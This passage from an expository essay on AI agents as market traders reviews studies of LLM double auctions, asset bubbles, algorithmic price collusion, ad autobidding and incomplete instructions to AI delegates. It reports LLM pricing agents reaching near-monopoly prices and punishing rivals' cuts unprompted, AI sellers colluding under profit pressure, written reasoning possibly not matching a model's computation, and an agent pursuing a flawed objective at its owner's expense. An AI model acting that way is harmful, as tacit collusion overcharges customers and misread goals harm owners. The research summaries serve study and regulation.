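Only the smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, improved steadily as people do, but in the last round its prices were still more than three times as dispersed as people's prices. The two larger models' markets drifted. Struski and colleagues were surprised that the weakest model did best, though they did not design the experiment to isolate the effect of size.

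The larger models lost much of the gain because most of their improvements to a standing offer were exactly one cent. Closing the gap between a $1.00 bid and a $3.00 ask a cent at a time takes 200 improvements, and a round has only 300 turns. Many of those turns produce nothing, because once the bid is around $1.90 and the ask around $2.10, ten of the original 22 traders can't improve on either without risking a loss. GPT-5.4 agents almost never traded until the spread had shrunk to nearly zero. Gemini agents accepted a spread of about 50 cents, which helps explain why they completed more trades.

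A zero-intelligence buyer with a limit of $3.00 who faces an ask of $2.00 crosses the spread one time in three. The trade happens, but the buyer gives up profit that a careful agent would have tried to keep. It makes sense for a careful agent to improve its price by only one cent, because that takes the lead in the queue just as a 25-cent improvement would and costs 24 cents less. A bigger concession would save time, but the benefit would go to everybody else. The agents also had little reason to hurry, since their instructions mentioned a cap on orders without saying what it was.

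Missed trades explain only part of the loss. The best two trades in this market are worth 60% of the possible gains and the best three are worth 80%, so an average of 2.2 trades could have realised at most 64%. GPT-5.4 realised 36% in that round, so the wrong traders often traded. In the last round GPT-5.4 mini averaged slightly more than six trades and still lost 9% of the possible gains, all of it because the wrong traders traded. Dispersed prices make such mistakes possible. At a price of $2.40, a seller with a cost of $2.25 can profit and take the place of one who could have supplied the good for $0.75.

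The models also differed in how they opened. In the GPT-5.4 markets, the first side to make an offer tried a wide range of prices, but the first agent to reply from the other side opened at exactly its own limit in all but one case. That offer left it no profit and revealed its owner's limit to the market. GPT-5.4 mini's sellers moved one cent at a time in over 90% of their improvements, while nearly 40% of its buyers' improvements were larger than 25 cents. Since the market is symmetric, this difference probably explains why the model's prices stayed above $2.00.

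Struski and colleagues could read the reasoning of only one model, Gemini. Its reasoning contained more words like "immediate" and "secure" just before it traded, and more words like "maximize" and "position" just before it moved its price by a cent. They treat this as suggestive, because a model's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its choice.

Gode and Sunder's 99% for random programs and GPT-5.4's 36% aren't quite comparable, because the two experiments used different costs and limits and Struski and colleagues ran no random traders of their own. I would still bet that random programs would beat GPT-5.4 in the same experiment. Struski and colleagues have published their code, so anyone could check by adding a one-line program.

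A longer round might also help. Struski and colleagues concede this but reply that a slower market loses gains on the way to equilibrium. Nobody seems to have published a rerun with newer models or a higher cap. The closest evidence comes from firms that set prices, rather than from a double auction, and it isn't encouraging. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), markets of four GPT agents had still not settled after 300 periods, because the agents kept moving their prices slightly towards their rivals'. Markets that mixed Gemini and Claude agents settled in all 20 runs.

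Different auction rules may suit AI agents better. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) describes simulated auctions on a local electricity grid. The AI bidders traded more and earned more in the early rounds than random bidders and programs that learn good prices by trial and error. The auction collects bids and asks and clears them together, so there is no spread for an agent to narrow in small steps while the others wait. Such auctions can be more efficient than continuous ones, according to Sunder, but they are slower to reveal a price.

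The failure to converge also makes collusion harder to detect. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that AI sellers collude sooner when someone pressures them to make a profit, but Struski and colleagues warn that high prices and one-cent undercutting also appear without collusion.

### A proof that double auctions find equilibrium

Sixty years after Smith's experiments, economists still had no good explanation of why prices in a double auction converge. *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (Pennanen, October 2026) offered one. In its model, each trader bids an indifference price, which is the most they could pay for a bundle without ending up worse off, given what they already own. After the market clears, traders submit new bids based on their new holdings.

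The two-trader economy illustrates this process. After A and B's early trade in the second section, A holds 8 units of good 1 and 6 of good 2, and B holds 2 and 4. If both bid their indifference prices in units of good 2, the auction clears when A sells about 0.90 units of good 1 at a price of 0.95. A then holds 7.10 units of good 1 and 6.86 of good 2, and B holds 2.90 and 3.14. In the next auction, A sells another 0.12 units at 0.999. After that, the traders have almost nothing left to gain, and both goods trade one for one.

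Pennanen proves a similar result for any number of traders and goods. No auction leaves anyone worse off, and the gains still available after $t$ auctions are at most $\gamma/t$ for some constant $\gamma$. Any combination of prices and holdings that the market keeps coming back to is a competitive equilibrium "with transfers", meaning an equilibrium for the holdings that the traders have by then, which trades at earlier prices have shifted. In the example, A ends with about 6.98 units of each good, but would have ended with seven if every trade had been at the equilibrium price.

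The theorem doesn't quite show that prices converge, since in principle they could keep moving between several equilibria. Prices did settle in Pennanen's numerical example, which had 100 traders and five assets. The price of the second asset rose from 0.159 to 0.690 in one step and reached 0.944 by the fifteenth auction. By the seventeenth, almost no gains from trade remained.

Whether this applies to delegates depends on whether they meet the assumptions. Each trader must have one fixed, concave utility function, where concave means roughly that a mix of two bundles has at least the average of their utilities. A delegate that switches between rankings could reverse in one auction the trades it made in the last. Each trader must also always want more of the good in which the market quotes prices, and must bid truthfully. An agent that bids well below its limit and raises its bid one cent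 at a time is not bidding truthfully. Pennanen cites studies in which such behaviour delays efficiency without preventing it, and Struski's stalled markets may be an extreme case of delay.

Truthful bidding is hard to guarantee in a small market. Aldridge cites a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about one buyer and one seller who keep their valuations private. If it is uncertain which of them values the good more, no trading rule can make every worthwhile trade happen while also giving both sides a reason to be truthful, letting both walk away and needing no subsidy.

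Preston McAfee's 1992 rule gives up at most one trade, the least valuable, and makes truthful bidding each trader's best strategy whatever the others do. In Smith's market the least valuable trade is worth nothing, so truthful agents would have realised all $7.50 of the gains from trade. Language models might not recognise that truthful bidding is their best strategy.

### Assets that traders can resell

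In Smith's market a buyer could not resell, so what a unit was worth to him didn't depend on anybody else. The buyer of a share or a house, however, cares what others will pay for it later. Inoua and Smith therefore restrict their claims for the market process to goods that people do not resell. If traders expect a rising price to keep rising, they buy, and their buying raises the price further. Bubbles form this way in laboratory markets even when everyone could calculate what the asset is worth.

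The first experiments with AI traders suggested that they would keep prices closer to a share's value than people do. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) gave twenty copies of a model 100 units of cash and four shares each. In every period, a share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal chance, and cash earned 5% interest. After 30 periods the experimenters bought back all shares at 14. The expected dividend divided by the interest rate is $0.7/0.05=14$, so a share was worth 14 throughout. The price typically differed from that value by about 0.7 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by about 5 with GPT-3.5. In markets with human traders, the average price differed from it by about 21. Three further markets mixed six models, and one of them had a bubble.

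Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, used nearly the same market with fourteen newer models and got a less reassuring result. Their agents expected recent price movements to continue, and they tended to sell shares that had gained and keep those that had lost, as many human investors do. Prices rose above fundamental value and then fell. The agents also acted on their forecasts more consistently than people do, which removes one of the limits that inattention places on human markets. Bubbles were significantly smaller when instructions discouraged these habits and larger when instructions encouraged them. Because the design was so similar to that of Henning and colleagues, the choice of models probably explains much of the difference in results, but the effect of the instructions shows that wording could explain some of it.

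Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, compared fifteen models in a simpler market. Six agents forecast the next price and never place an order. A formula turns their forecasts into today's price:

$$p_t=\frac{\text{average forecast of }p_{t+1}+3}{1.05}.$$

The average dividend is 3 and the interest rate is 5%, so the asset is worth 60. If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. If they all forecast 120, the price is about 117, so a wrong forecast that they all share turns out to be nearly right. A price that stayed above 300 for at least three periods counted as a bubble.

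Five models produced bubbles, four in every run. Three others, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, stayed at or very near 60. The other seven produced no bubbles, but their forecasts were biased or the price wandered. People had produced bubbles in five of six markets with the same design. Saxena and colleagues suspect that models of middling ability are the most prone to bubbles because weak models fail to extrapolate a trend and strong ones calculate the fundamental value.

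That pattern held only when every agent ran on the same model, so better models may not eventually solve the problem. When six different models traded together, about half of 50 runs had a bubble, although only two of the six produced bubbles when trading only with copies of themselves. A developer who tests a delegate only against copies of itself could therefore miss how it behaves among delegates that run on other models.

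Among five agents that followed the trend, the strong models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, both began by forecasting 60 but switched to following the trend because their initial forecasts earned less than they could have made. Gemini 3 Flash tried to predict what the others would forecast and earned an average of 536 per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini. Its forecasts made the price swings sharper, while GPT-5 Mini's more cautious forecasts dampened them. If the two had been delegates, Gemini 3 Flash would have served its owner better but would also have done more to destabilise the price for everyone else.

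## Two markets already run by algorithms: retail pricing and advertising

In retail pricing and online advertising, algorithms already trade for real owners, unlike the AI agents in the double-auction experiments, whose owners were imaginary. Petrol stations let software set the price at the pump, and advertisers let software bid for each view of an ad. Retail pricing tests the assumption of price-taking, because a program that posts prices can learn how its rival reacts to them. Advertising tests the assumption of utility maximisation, because many bidding programs are designed to maximise something other than value minus payment.

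### Two programs that learn to charge more

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates a market in which two pricing programs compete. Each program sells one product, which costs 1 to make, and customers regard the two products as similar but not identical. If both sellers took prices as given, they would sell at cost. But because the products differ, each seller can charge more without losing every customer. When each charges whatever earns it the most against the other's current price, both end up at about 1.47. Economists call this the competitive price, even though neither seller is taking prices as given. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.93.

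The programs use Q-learning, a form of trial and error that keeps a table of estimates. Each program can charge one of 15 prices, and it remembers only the two prices from the period before. There are 225 such pairs, so the table has 225 rows and 15 columns. The entry $Q(s,a)$ estimates the present and future profit from charging price $a$ when the last pair of prices was $s$. After each period, the program updates the entry it has just used:

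$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[\pi+\delta\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the profit the program has just earned, $s'$ is the new pair of prices, $\delta=0.95$ is the weight on the next period, and $\alpha$ sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. At first the program picks prices at random, but it does so less and less often, until it nearly always picks the price with the highest entry. It is given no information about demand or collusion, and the two programs can't communicate except through their prices.

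Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with a profit index,

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar\pi-\pi^N}{\pi^M-\pi^N},$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit once the programs have settled, $\pi^N$ is the profit at the competitive price and $\pi^M$ is the profit at the monopoly price. In the main experiment $\Delta$ was 0.85. By their demand formula, a seller earns about 0.22 per period at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price, so an index of 0.85 means profits about 44% above the competitive level. The index stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across 10,000 combinations of learning settings. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. Human sellers in the early laboratory experiments rarely managed to collude in threes and almost never in fours, although some later groups did about as well as the programs.

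The programs learn very slowly. With typical settings they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, or eight years at one price change every five minutes. Firms could train their programs in a simulation first, but what a program learns there may not help much against a different rival. Some sellers nevertheless use software that learns. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding that 27% of companies offering repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning.

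### Whether the programs punish each other

Economists usually reserve the word "collusion" for high prices that sellers defend by punishing anyone who undercuts them. Suppose both programs charge 1.775, a typical result. Under the same demand formula, a seller who drops its price to about 1.60 raises its profit for that period from 0.32 to 0.35. It will keep its price at 1.775 only if it expects the cut to lose it more in later periods than it gains now.

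To test how the programs respond to a price cut, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period and let the other react. The rival cut its price too, and both prices climbed back over the next five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first program's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. High prices also largely disappeared when programs could not punish a cut or when punishment would do little to deter one. Programs without memory, which could not punish a past cut, earned only a little more than the competitive profit. With $\delta=0.35$, which gives future profits much less weight, the index fell to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could come from rounding to the 15 permitted prices.

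In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) doubt that this pattern is punishment. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and got the same reaction to a forced cut. On average, the program forced to make the cut gained 0.035 at once and lost 0.208 afterwards. They then switched off learning and examined what the finished tables would do in other situations.

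When one program was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, its rival responded with the same price war in 960 of the pairs. Epivent and Lambin had found this earlier. A rule that punishes every departure from an agreed price could produce this response, but punishing a price increase is an odd way to protect high prices. In 914 pairs, all 225 possible starting points led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. Prices in those pairs would have recovered from any disturbance, so their recovery after a cut is not evidence that the rival has finished punishing the program that made it. Calvano and colleagues had reported nearly the same result for 92% of their sessions and took it to mean that the programs reliably resume cooperation.

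The programs also did badly against a rival that does punish undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote a program that keeps its price high until someone undercuts it, then charges the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the trained programs undercut it and lost the high price for good.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's most important test worked out the best possible plan against each trained program. A seller following that plan would earn 17.5% more, on average, than the trained programs earned against each other. This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that in about half of their sessions each program was playing a best reply to the other, and that the average program gave up only 0.2% of its profit. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier check only considered changing one price and then returning to the learned table, whereas a seller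 could keep deviating. The earlier paper describes solving a system of linear equations, which fits that reading. Differences in training also explain part of the gap, since the gain was 10.4% in a small sample of five pairs that met Calvano's stricter standard for having settled.

One observation from Calvano and colleagues still supports punishment. After a small forced cut, both programs briefly went below the forced price, which would be unexpected if prices were simply drifting back to rest. But a table with 225 rows can send prices back by any route, including a low one. On balance, the programs do retaliate, which makes a simple price cut unprofitable. Retaliation would not protect the high price from a seller who planned several periods ahead. The high price lasts because neither program uses such a plan.

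### Too little exploration and mistaken estimates

This suggests a different explanation for the high prices. While both programs still choose at random, each estimates the profit from low prices against a random rival. Later, when both charge high prices, neither tries low ones often enough to correct those estimates. Hadfield and Koh cite work by Abada and Lambin in which forcing the programs to explore pushes prices towards the competitive level. Hadfield and Koh also describe trading programs that permanently stop making aggressive trades after a run of bad luck lowers their estimates of what those trades earn.

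If this explanation is right, better feedback should bring prices down. One of the studies reviewed in *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) compared programs that learn only what their own price earned with programs that also learn what every other price would have earned. Only the second kind reached competitive prices, although neither kind had the memory needed to punish rivals.

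Sellers can go wrong in the same direction with much simpler software. Suppose that production costs nothing and seller 1's sales are

$$q_1=10-2p_1+p_2,$$

with the same formula for seller 2. The competitive price is 3.33 and the monopoly price is 5. Now let each seller estimate demand from its own prices and sales alone. If the rival's price has tended to rise by $r$ whenever the seller's own price rose by 1, the data will suggest that raising the price by 1 costs only $2-r$ sales, when it really costs 2. A seller who believes this raises its price, and the two settle at

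$$p=\frac{10}{3-r}.$$

The two sellers charge the competitive price when $r=0$, 4 when $r=0.5$, and the monopoly price when $r=1$. Each chooses the best price given its beliefs about demand, and neither threatens the other.

It is an open question why the two prices would move together. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) reports that two other groups found that something has to link the sellers, such as experimenting at the same time or copying each other's prices, and that independent experiments lead to the competitive price. The paper itself finds the opposite, that repeated estimating and repricing creates the correlation even though the sellers experiment independently. These results are all theoretical and concern stylised markets. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) points out that much of the other theory is simpler still,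 because it reduces competition to a repeated prisoner's dilemma with fixed payoffs.

Algorithms more advanced than Q-learning could learn real collusion. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) tested one class of them in the same kind of market. In some runs, the programs learned high prices that were best replies to each other, and they did so much faster than Q-learning. Unlike a Q-learning table, these programs use the fact that neighbouring prices have similar effects.

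What regulators can do depends on why prices stay high. A government could forbid algorithms that make threats, but the ban wouldn't solve the problem if mistaken estimates keep prices high. Aaron Roth, a computer scientist who has worked on this question, said in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) that "it's hard to figure out what to rule out". Separating programs that trained together lowers prices for a while. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from different pairs, with learning still off, prices fell from 67% of the way between the competitive and monopoly levels to 13%. But Calvano and colleagues had left learning on after a similar exchange, and most of the extra profit returned in less than a tenth of the original training time. An auditor who compares prices with costs can also be fooled, because a high price looks competitive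 if the auditor overestimates the seller's costs.

### German petrol stations

The best field evidence comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report their prices to a public database and pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from behaviour. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), explain the method in a summary with the same title. The team looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how strongly it responded to crude oil prices and to the weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these four measures had their sharpest break within the same four weeks. About a fifth of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

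Adopters might have raised their margins anyway, for instance because their neighbourhoods were growing. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, reasoning that headquarters help with the cost. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, with a much weaker effect for stations without a local competitor. In markets with only two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where every station had adopted than where none had. An earlier draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gave 9% instead of 15% and 28% instead of almost 40%, and the older figures still circulate.

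These results are hard to explain by better forecasting alone, since a monopolist would gain from that too. But they assume that a brand's headquarters did not introduce a new pricing policy along with the software. If it did, the estimated effect of the software would include the effect of the policy. Clark and Ershov also say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any brand or software company. Nobody outside the companies knows whether neighbouring stations bought the same software. If they did, it might have coordinated their prices by pooling their data.

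In markets where every station had adopted pricing software, stations became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut immediately with a cut of their own, but their response to price increases did not change. This looks more like punishment than the behavior of the Q-learning programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested, which started a price war after either a cut or an increase. The stations' software seems to distinguish between the two. It may have learned to punish cuts, or it may simply follow an instruction to match lower prices, and either would make undercutting less attractive.

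### Language models as price-setters

Language models do not need the long training that made Q-learning seem impractical. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had them set prices in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw all past prices and its own sales, but not the demand formula. It was instructed in plain language to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention colluding, retaliating or avoiding price wars, or disclose that the rival was also a program. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. In a revision of August 2026, Fish and colleagues report that the result also holds with the much more capable GPT-5.2, and when the two firms use different pricing agents. Q-learning programs, in contrast, mostly stopped coordinating when matched with a rival trained in a different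 pair.

Small differences in the instructions mattered a lot. Fish and colleagues compared two versions that differed only in the last lines of the opening paragraph. One repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price would sell more units. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first brought profits close to a monopolist's. An owner who tells an agent to focus on long-run profit probably doesn't intend it to behave like a cartel, but customers may still pay cartel prices.

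Fish and colleagues then tested whether concerns about a price war in the agent's written reasoning contributed to high prices. They reset the simulation to an earlier moment and replaced the agent's reasoning with a passage from another session that advised against starting a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than a correlation because everything else at that moment was the same. The agents also followed the pattern of reward and punishment, responding to a rival's low price with low prices for several periods. No one yet knows what in their training leads language models to reason so cautiously about price wars.

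High prices alone would be weaker evidence of collusion, since the AI traders in the double auctions of Struski and colleagues often missed the competitive price with no sign of it. A better benchmark than the competitive price would be the price the same agents charge when collusion can't work, for example when they can't see each other's past prices. Calvano and colleagues made that comparison for Q-learning by removing the programs' memory.

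Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu are among the businesses that have adopted generative AI for pricing, according to Fish and colleagues. Competition law in most countries punishes agreements between firms, and two agents that never communicate have not made an agreement. But officials may not accept ignorance as a defence. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

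### Programs that bid for advertisements

When someone opens a web page, the site often auctions the ad space while the page loads. No advertiser could bid by hand in thousands of these auctions, so it gives a goal to a program that bids for it. The program might try to get as many sales as possible within a daily budget of 500 dollars, or as many as possible while spending at most 20 dollars per sale. The limit on spending per sale is called a return-on-spend constraint.

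The buyer in a textbook auction maximises value minus payment, so it buys an ad only if that ad is worth its price. A program with a return-on-spend constraint maximises total value and only has to keep total payments within bounds. Let $v_j$ be the value of ad $j$, measured so that the owner's target allows one unit of spending per unit of value. Let $p_j$ be its price, and let $x_j$ be 1 if the program buys the ad and 0 if not. The program's problem is

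$$\max\sum_j v_jx_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j p_jx_j\le\sum_j v_jx_j.$$

If one more unit of room in the constraint would let the program gain $\lambda$ units of value elsewhere, it should buy ad $j$ when $v_j+\lambda(v_j-p_j)\ge0$, which means

$$p_j\le\left(1+\frac1\lambda\right)v_j.$$

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The program can therefore follow this rule by bidding the right-hand side for every ad. Each bid is the ad's value times the same multiplier, which is above 1. The program will pay more for some ads than they are worth, as long as it has bought others cheaply enough to make up for it.

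### An auction that loses half the value

In one example, two bidders compete for two ads. Bidder 1 values ad X at 1 and ad Y at a tiny amount $e$, say 0.01. Bidder 2 values Y at 1 and X at 0. The total value is highest, at 2, when bidder 1 gets X and bidder 2 gets Y.

Nobody else wants X, so bidder 1 gets it for nothing. It now has a value of 1 and no spending, so its constraint lets it pay 1 for Y. With a multiplier slightly above 100, it bids just over 1 for Y. Bidder 2 can't beat that without paying more than Y is worth to it, and it has no other purchase to make up the difference. Bidder 1 therefore wins both ads and meets its constraint, paying 1 for a value of $1+e$. The total value is 1.01, when 2 was possible.

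If both programs had maximised value minus payment, each would have bid its true value in a second-price auction, and bidder 2 would have won Y. The loss therefore comes from the programs' objective, though that objective doesn't always cause a loss. If bidder 2's program bids 2 for Y, bidder 1 can't afford to outbid it, so bidder 2 wins and pays bidder 1's bid, which may be as little as 0.01. Both outcomes are equilibria, and which one occurs may depend on whose program raises its bids first.

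Outcomes cannot get much worse than the bad equilibrium. Gagan Aggarwal, Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru and Aranyak Mehta proved in *Autobidding with Constraints* (2019) that programs of this kind always achieve at least half of the best possible total. Their theorem covers more general constraints, but the argument for return on spend is short. The right bidder for an ad is the one that gets it in the division with the highest total.

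1. A program loses nothing by bidding at least its value, because an ad bought at or below its value never makes the constraint harder to meet.
2. If an ad goes to the wrong bidder, the right bidder therefore bid at least its own value and lost, so the winner pays at least that much.
3. The best possible total is then at most the value of the ads that went to the right bidders plus the payments for the others.
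4. If $V$ is the total value in equilibrium, the first part is at most $V$. The payments are also at most $V$, because no program pays more in total than it receives in value. The best possible total is at most $2V$.

In the example, X contributes 1 to the first part and the payment for Y contributes 1 to the second. As $e$ shrinks, the total value approaches half of the best possible, so no better general guarantee exists for this auction.

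The bad outcome is Pareto efficient when judged by the programs' objectives. Bidder 1's program counts only value, and giving up Y would reduce it. But if the owners care about profit, both would gain if owner 2 bought Y from owner 1 for 0.50. Owner 1 made a profit of 0.01, while a program that maximised profit could have made 1. An owner may choose an objective that counts only value to put pressure on a rival, but many presumably choose it because a target per sale is easy to state.

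### First-price auctions and budgets

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. *Pacing Equilibrium in First-Price Auction Markets* (2019), by Vincent Conitzer, Christian Kroer and colleagues, studies programs that make a budget last by "pacing", which means bidding the same fraction of each ad's value. A program bids the full value unless that would exceed its budget, in which case it uses the fraction at which it spends exactly its budget. The paper shows that the result is a competitive equilibrium.

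Let X and Y now each stand for many views, which two bidders can share. Bidder 1 has a budget of 3 and values all of X at 4 and all of Y at 2. Bidder 2 has a budget of 1 and values all of X at 1 and all of Y at 2. In equilibrium, both bid two thirds of their values, so X costs 2.67 and Y costs 1.33. Bidder 1 spends its whole budget on all of X and a quarter of Y, and bidder 2 spends its whole budget on the rest of Y. Both get 1.5 units of value per unit of money from everything they buy, while bidder 2 would get only 0.375 from X. At these prices, neither bidder can afford anything better, and supply equals demand.

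The same reasoning works for any number of bidders. A program that bids a fraction $\alpha$ of its values pays $\alpha v_j$ for each ad it wins. Every other ad costs at least $\alpha v_j$, since someone else bid that much or more. So the program gets $1/\alpha$ of value per unit of money on its purchases, and no other ad would give it more. By the first welfare theorem, the outcome is efficient, at least by the programs' own valuations. This holds whether a program maximises value or value minus payment, because spending its whole budget on the ads that give the most value per unit of money does both.

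These equilibria are also easy to find. In a first-price auction, a rival's higher bid can take an ad away from a program but can't make it pay more for an ad it keeps. So if two sets of fractions both keep every program within its budget, the set that gives each program the higher of its two fractions does too. This means there is a single highest set, which is the equilibrium. A computer can find it quickly by solving a convex optimisation problem, where any solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall.

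In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest losing bid. If bidder 2 bids more for an ad it won't win, bidder 1 pays more for that ad and has to lower all its other bids to stay within budget, which may let bidder 2 win something else more cheaply. An equilibrium still exists, but there may be several. Xi Chen, Christian Kroer and Rachitesh Kumar proved in *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (2021) that finding even an approximate one is PPAD-complete. This puts the problem in the same class as finding a Nash equilibrium of an arbitrary game, for which no one knows a fast general method. Programs that adjust their bids step by step, as Walras's auctioneer adjusted prices, are therefore unlikely to reach equilibrium quickly in every market.

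### What decides which result holds

The contrast depends as much on how the programs bid as on the auction format, as the two-ad example with $e=0.01$ shows.

| Auction and bidding | Winner of Y | Total value | Bidder 1's value minus payment | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, both maximise value minus payment | Bidder 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Second-price, return-on-spend, bidder 1 bids high for Y | Bidder 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
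| Second-price, return-on-spend, bidder 2 bids high for Y | Bidder 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.01 to 1 |
| First-price, return-on-spend, one multiplier for all bids | Bidder 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| First-price, return-on-spend, a separate bid for each ad | Bidder 1 | 1.01 | about 0.01 | about 1 |

In the fourth row, bidder 1 pays its own bid for X, so a multiplier of 1 leaves no slack to spend on Y, and a higher multiplier would break its constraint. When every program uses a multiplier of 1, each ad goes to whoever values it most. This is efficient, but the seller of the ads takes all the gains, including a full 1 for an ad that nobody else wanted.

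Bidder 1 can do better by bidding separately for each ad, as in the last row. It offers almost nothing for X, wins it anyway and spends the savings on Y, which brings back the loss seen in the second-price auction. The competitive equilibrium with budgets has the same weakness. In that example, bidder 1 paid 2.67 for X although its rival bid only 0.67, and it could have kept most of the difference. A program that uses one multiplier for every ad behaves as a price-taker and gives up this gain. Conitzer and colleagues calculated that advertisers in markets based on real auction data would gain little by departing from the equilibrium, presumably because most ads there have several serious bidders.

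Google moved its exchange for display ads from second-price to first-price auctions in 2019, which should favour the efficient result. But advertisers' software has since adopted "bid shading", in which it estimates for each auction how far it can lower a bid and still win. It therefore no longer uses a single multiplier across auctions. To the extent that it shades bids well, the market resembles the last row of the table more than the row above it.

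## How an incomplete instruction becomes a wrong purchase

Advertisers can write down the goal they give a bidding program, even if it is a poor one, but someone who asks an AI agent to buy coffee or book a hotel leaves out much of what she wants. Suppose that prices are fixed and that there is one owner and one delegate. Then neither rivals nor market movements can explain a bad purchase.

### Why owners leave things out

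A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, even though it states the quantity, date and price. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the parties presumably don't expect the seller to deliver after a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas. The parties could add clauses for both cases and still miss others, because even ten contingencies that may or may not occur combine into 1,024 situations.

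Goods also have more attributes than anyone would list. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) describes a simulated shopping test built from the catalogue of the clothing chain H&M. Each item had, on average, about 37 features that a shopper might care about, and the simulated shoppers started with preferences about roughly four.

Even a patient owner can't put some preferences into words. A first-time hiker may not know that boots come in different widths, or that tread depth affects where she can walk safely. Saracay and colleagues use an old distinction from the economics of information between three kinds of feature. A buyer can state her preference about a "search" feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. She needs to see examples to recognise what she likes in an "experience" feature, and she needs an explanation to form a view about a "credence" feature,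 such as the choice between two similar fabrics. When the researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater, nobody could answer all ten questions directly. People who asked for examples could then state a preference in 85% of cases, and people who asked for an explanation could do so in 75%.

### What fills the gaps when the agent is human

Employers cope with incomplete contracts every day. In an example that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow from AI safety research, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later somebody puts a vase in its path. The robot's objective rewards moving boxes and has no term for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human worker whose contract pays only per box would walk around the vase.

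The worker does so because her contract contains more than its written terms. A court might make her pay for the vase, her employer might fire her, other people would think badly of her, and she would probably feel guilty. Both sides know this when they sign, so the employer can hire her without listing every fragile object. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need a similar ability to predict what a community would condemn. A fixed rule such as "change as little as possible" would not replace that ability, because people would not mind a broken vase if the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment.

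### Where the comparison breaks down

When Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote in 2018, software seemed clearly to lack this common sense. Language models have since acquired a good deal of it. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) removed a negotiated clause from each of three real contracts, described a dispute that the clause would have settled, and asked readers to pick its content from four options. Ordinary people were right 55% of the time, lawyers 59%, and six language models 88%. The models did almost as well on another 119 contracts, most of them from 2026.

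But the models did much better with conventional terms. In the larger set, they recovered 93.6% of the clauses that followed the usual practice and 59.8% of those that departed from it. Another model sorted the clauses into these groups, so the figures are approximate. A delegate that performed the same way would guess well for an owner with ordinary wants but often guess wrong for one with unusual wants. It would also have less evidence, since a contract runs for pages and a shopping request may be one line long. When Arbel and Hoffman gave the models only the titles of the three contracts, accuracy fell to 68%.

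A delegate may also know what its owner would want and not do it. A worker who doesn't care about vases still avoids breaking them because she would have to pay for the damage. Penalties work on a delegate only if they change what it does, and *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes measuring whether they do rather than assuming it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) also notes that the law does not generally treat an AI agent as a person who is liable for a breach.

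A human agent has interests of her own, and her employer has to pay her to put them aside. An AI agent is supposed to have only the goal its designers and owner give it, so in this respect it should be easier to manage. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept this difference but think it matters less than it seems. Once the AI agent's objective departs from what the owner wants, the agent pursues that objective at the owner's expense, much as a self-interested employee would pursue her own interests. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) observes that an AI agent may also change during the relationship. Standard theory treats the agent as fixed once the principal has delegated a task, but a developer can update a model a week later.

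### A theorem about unnamed attributes

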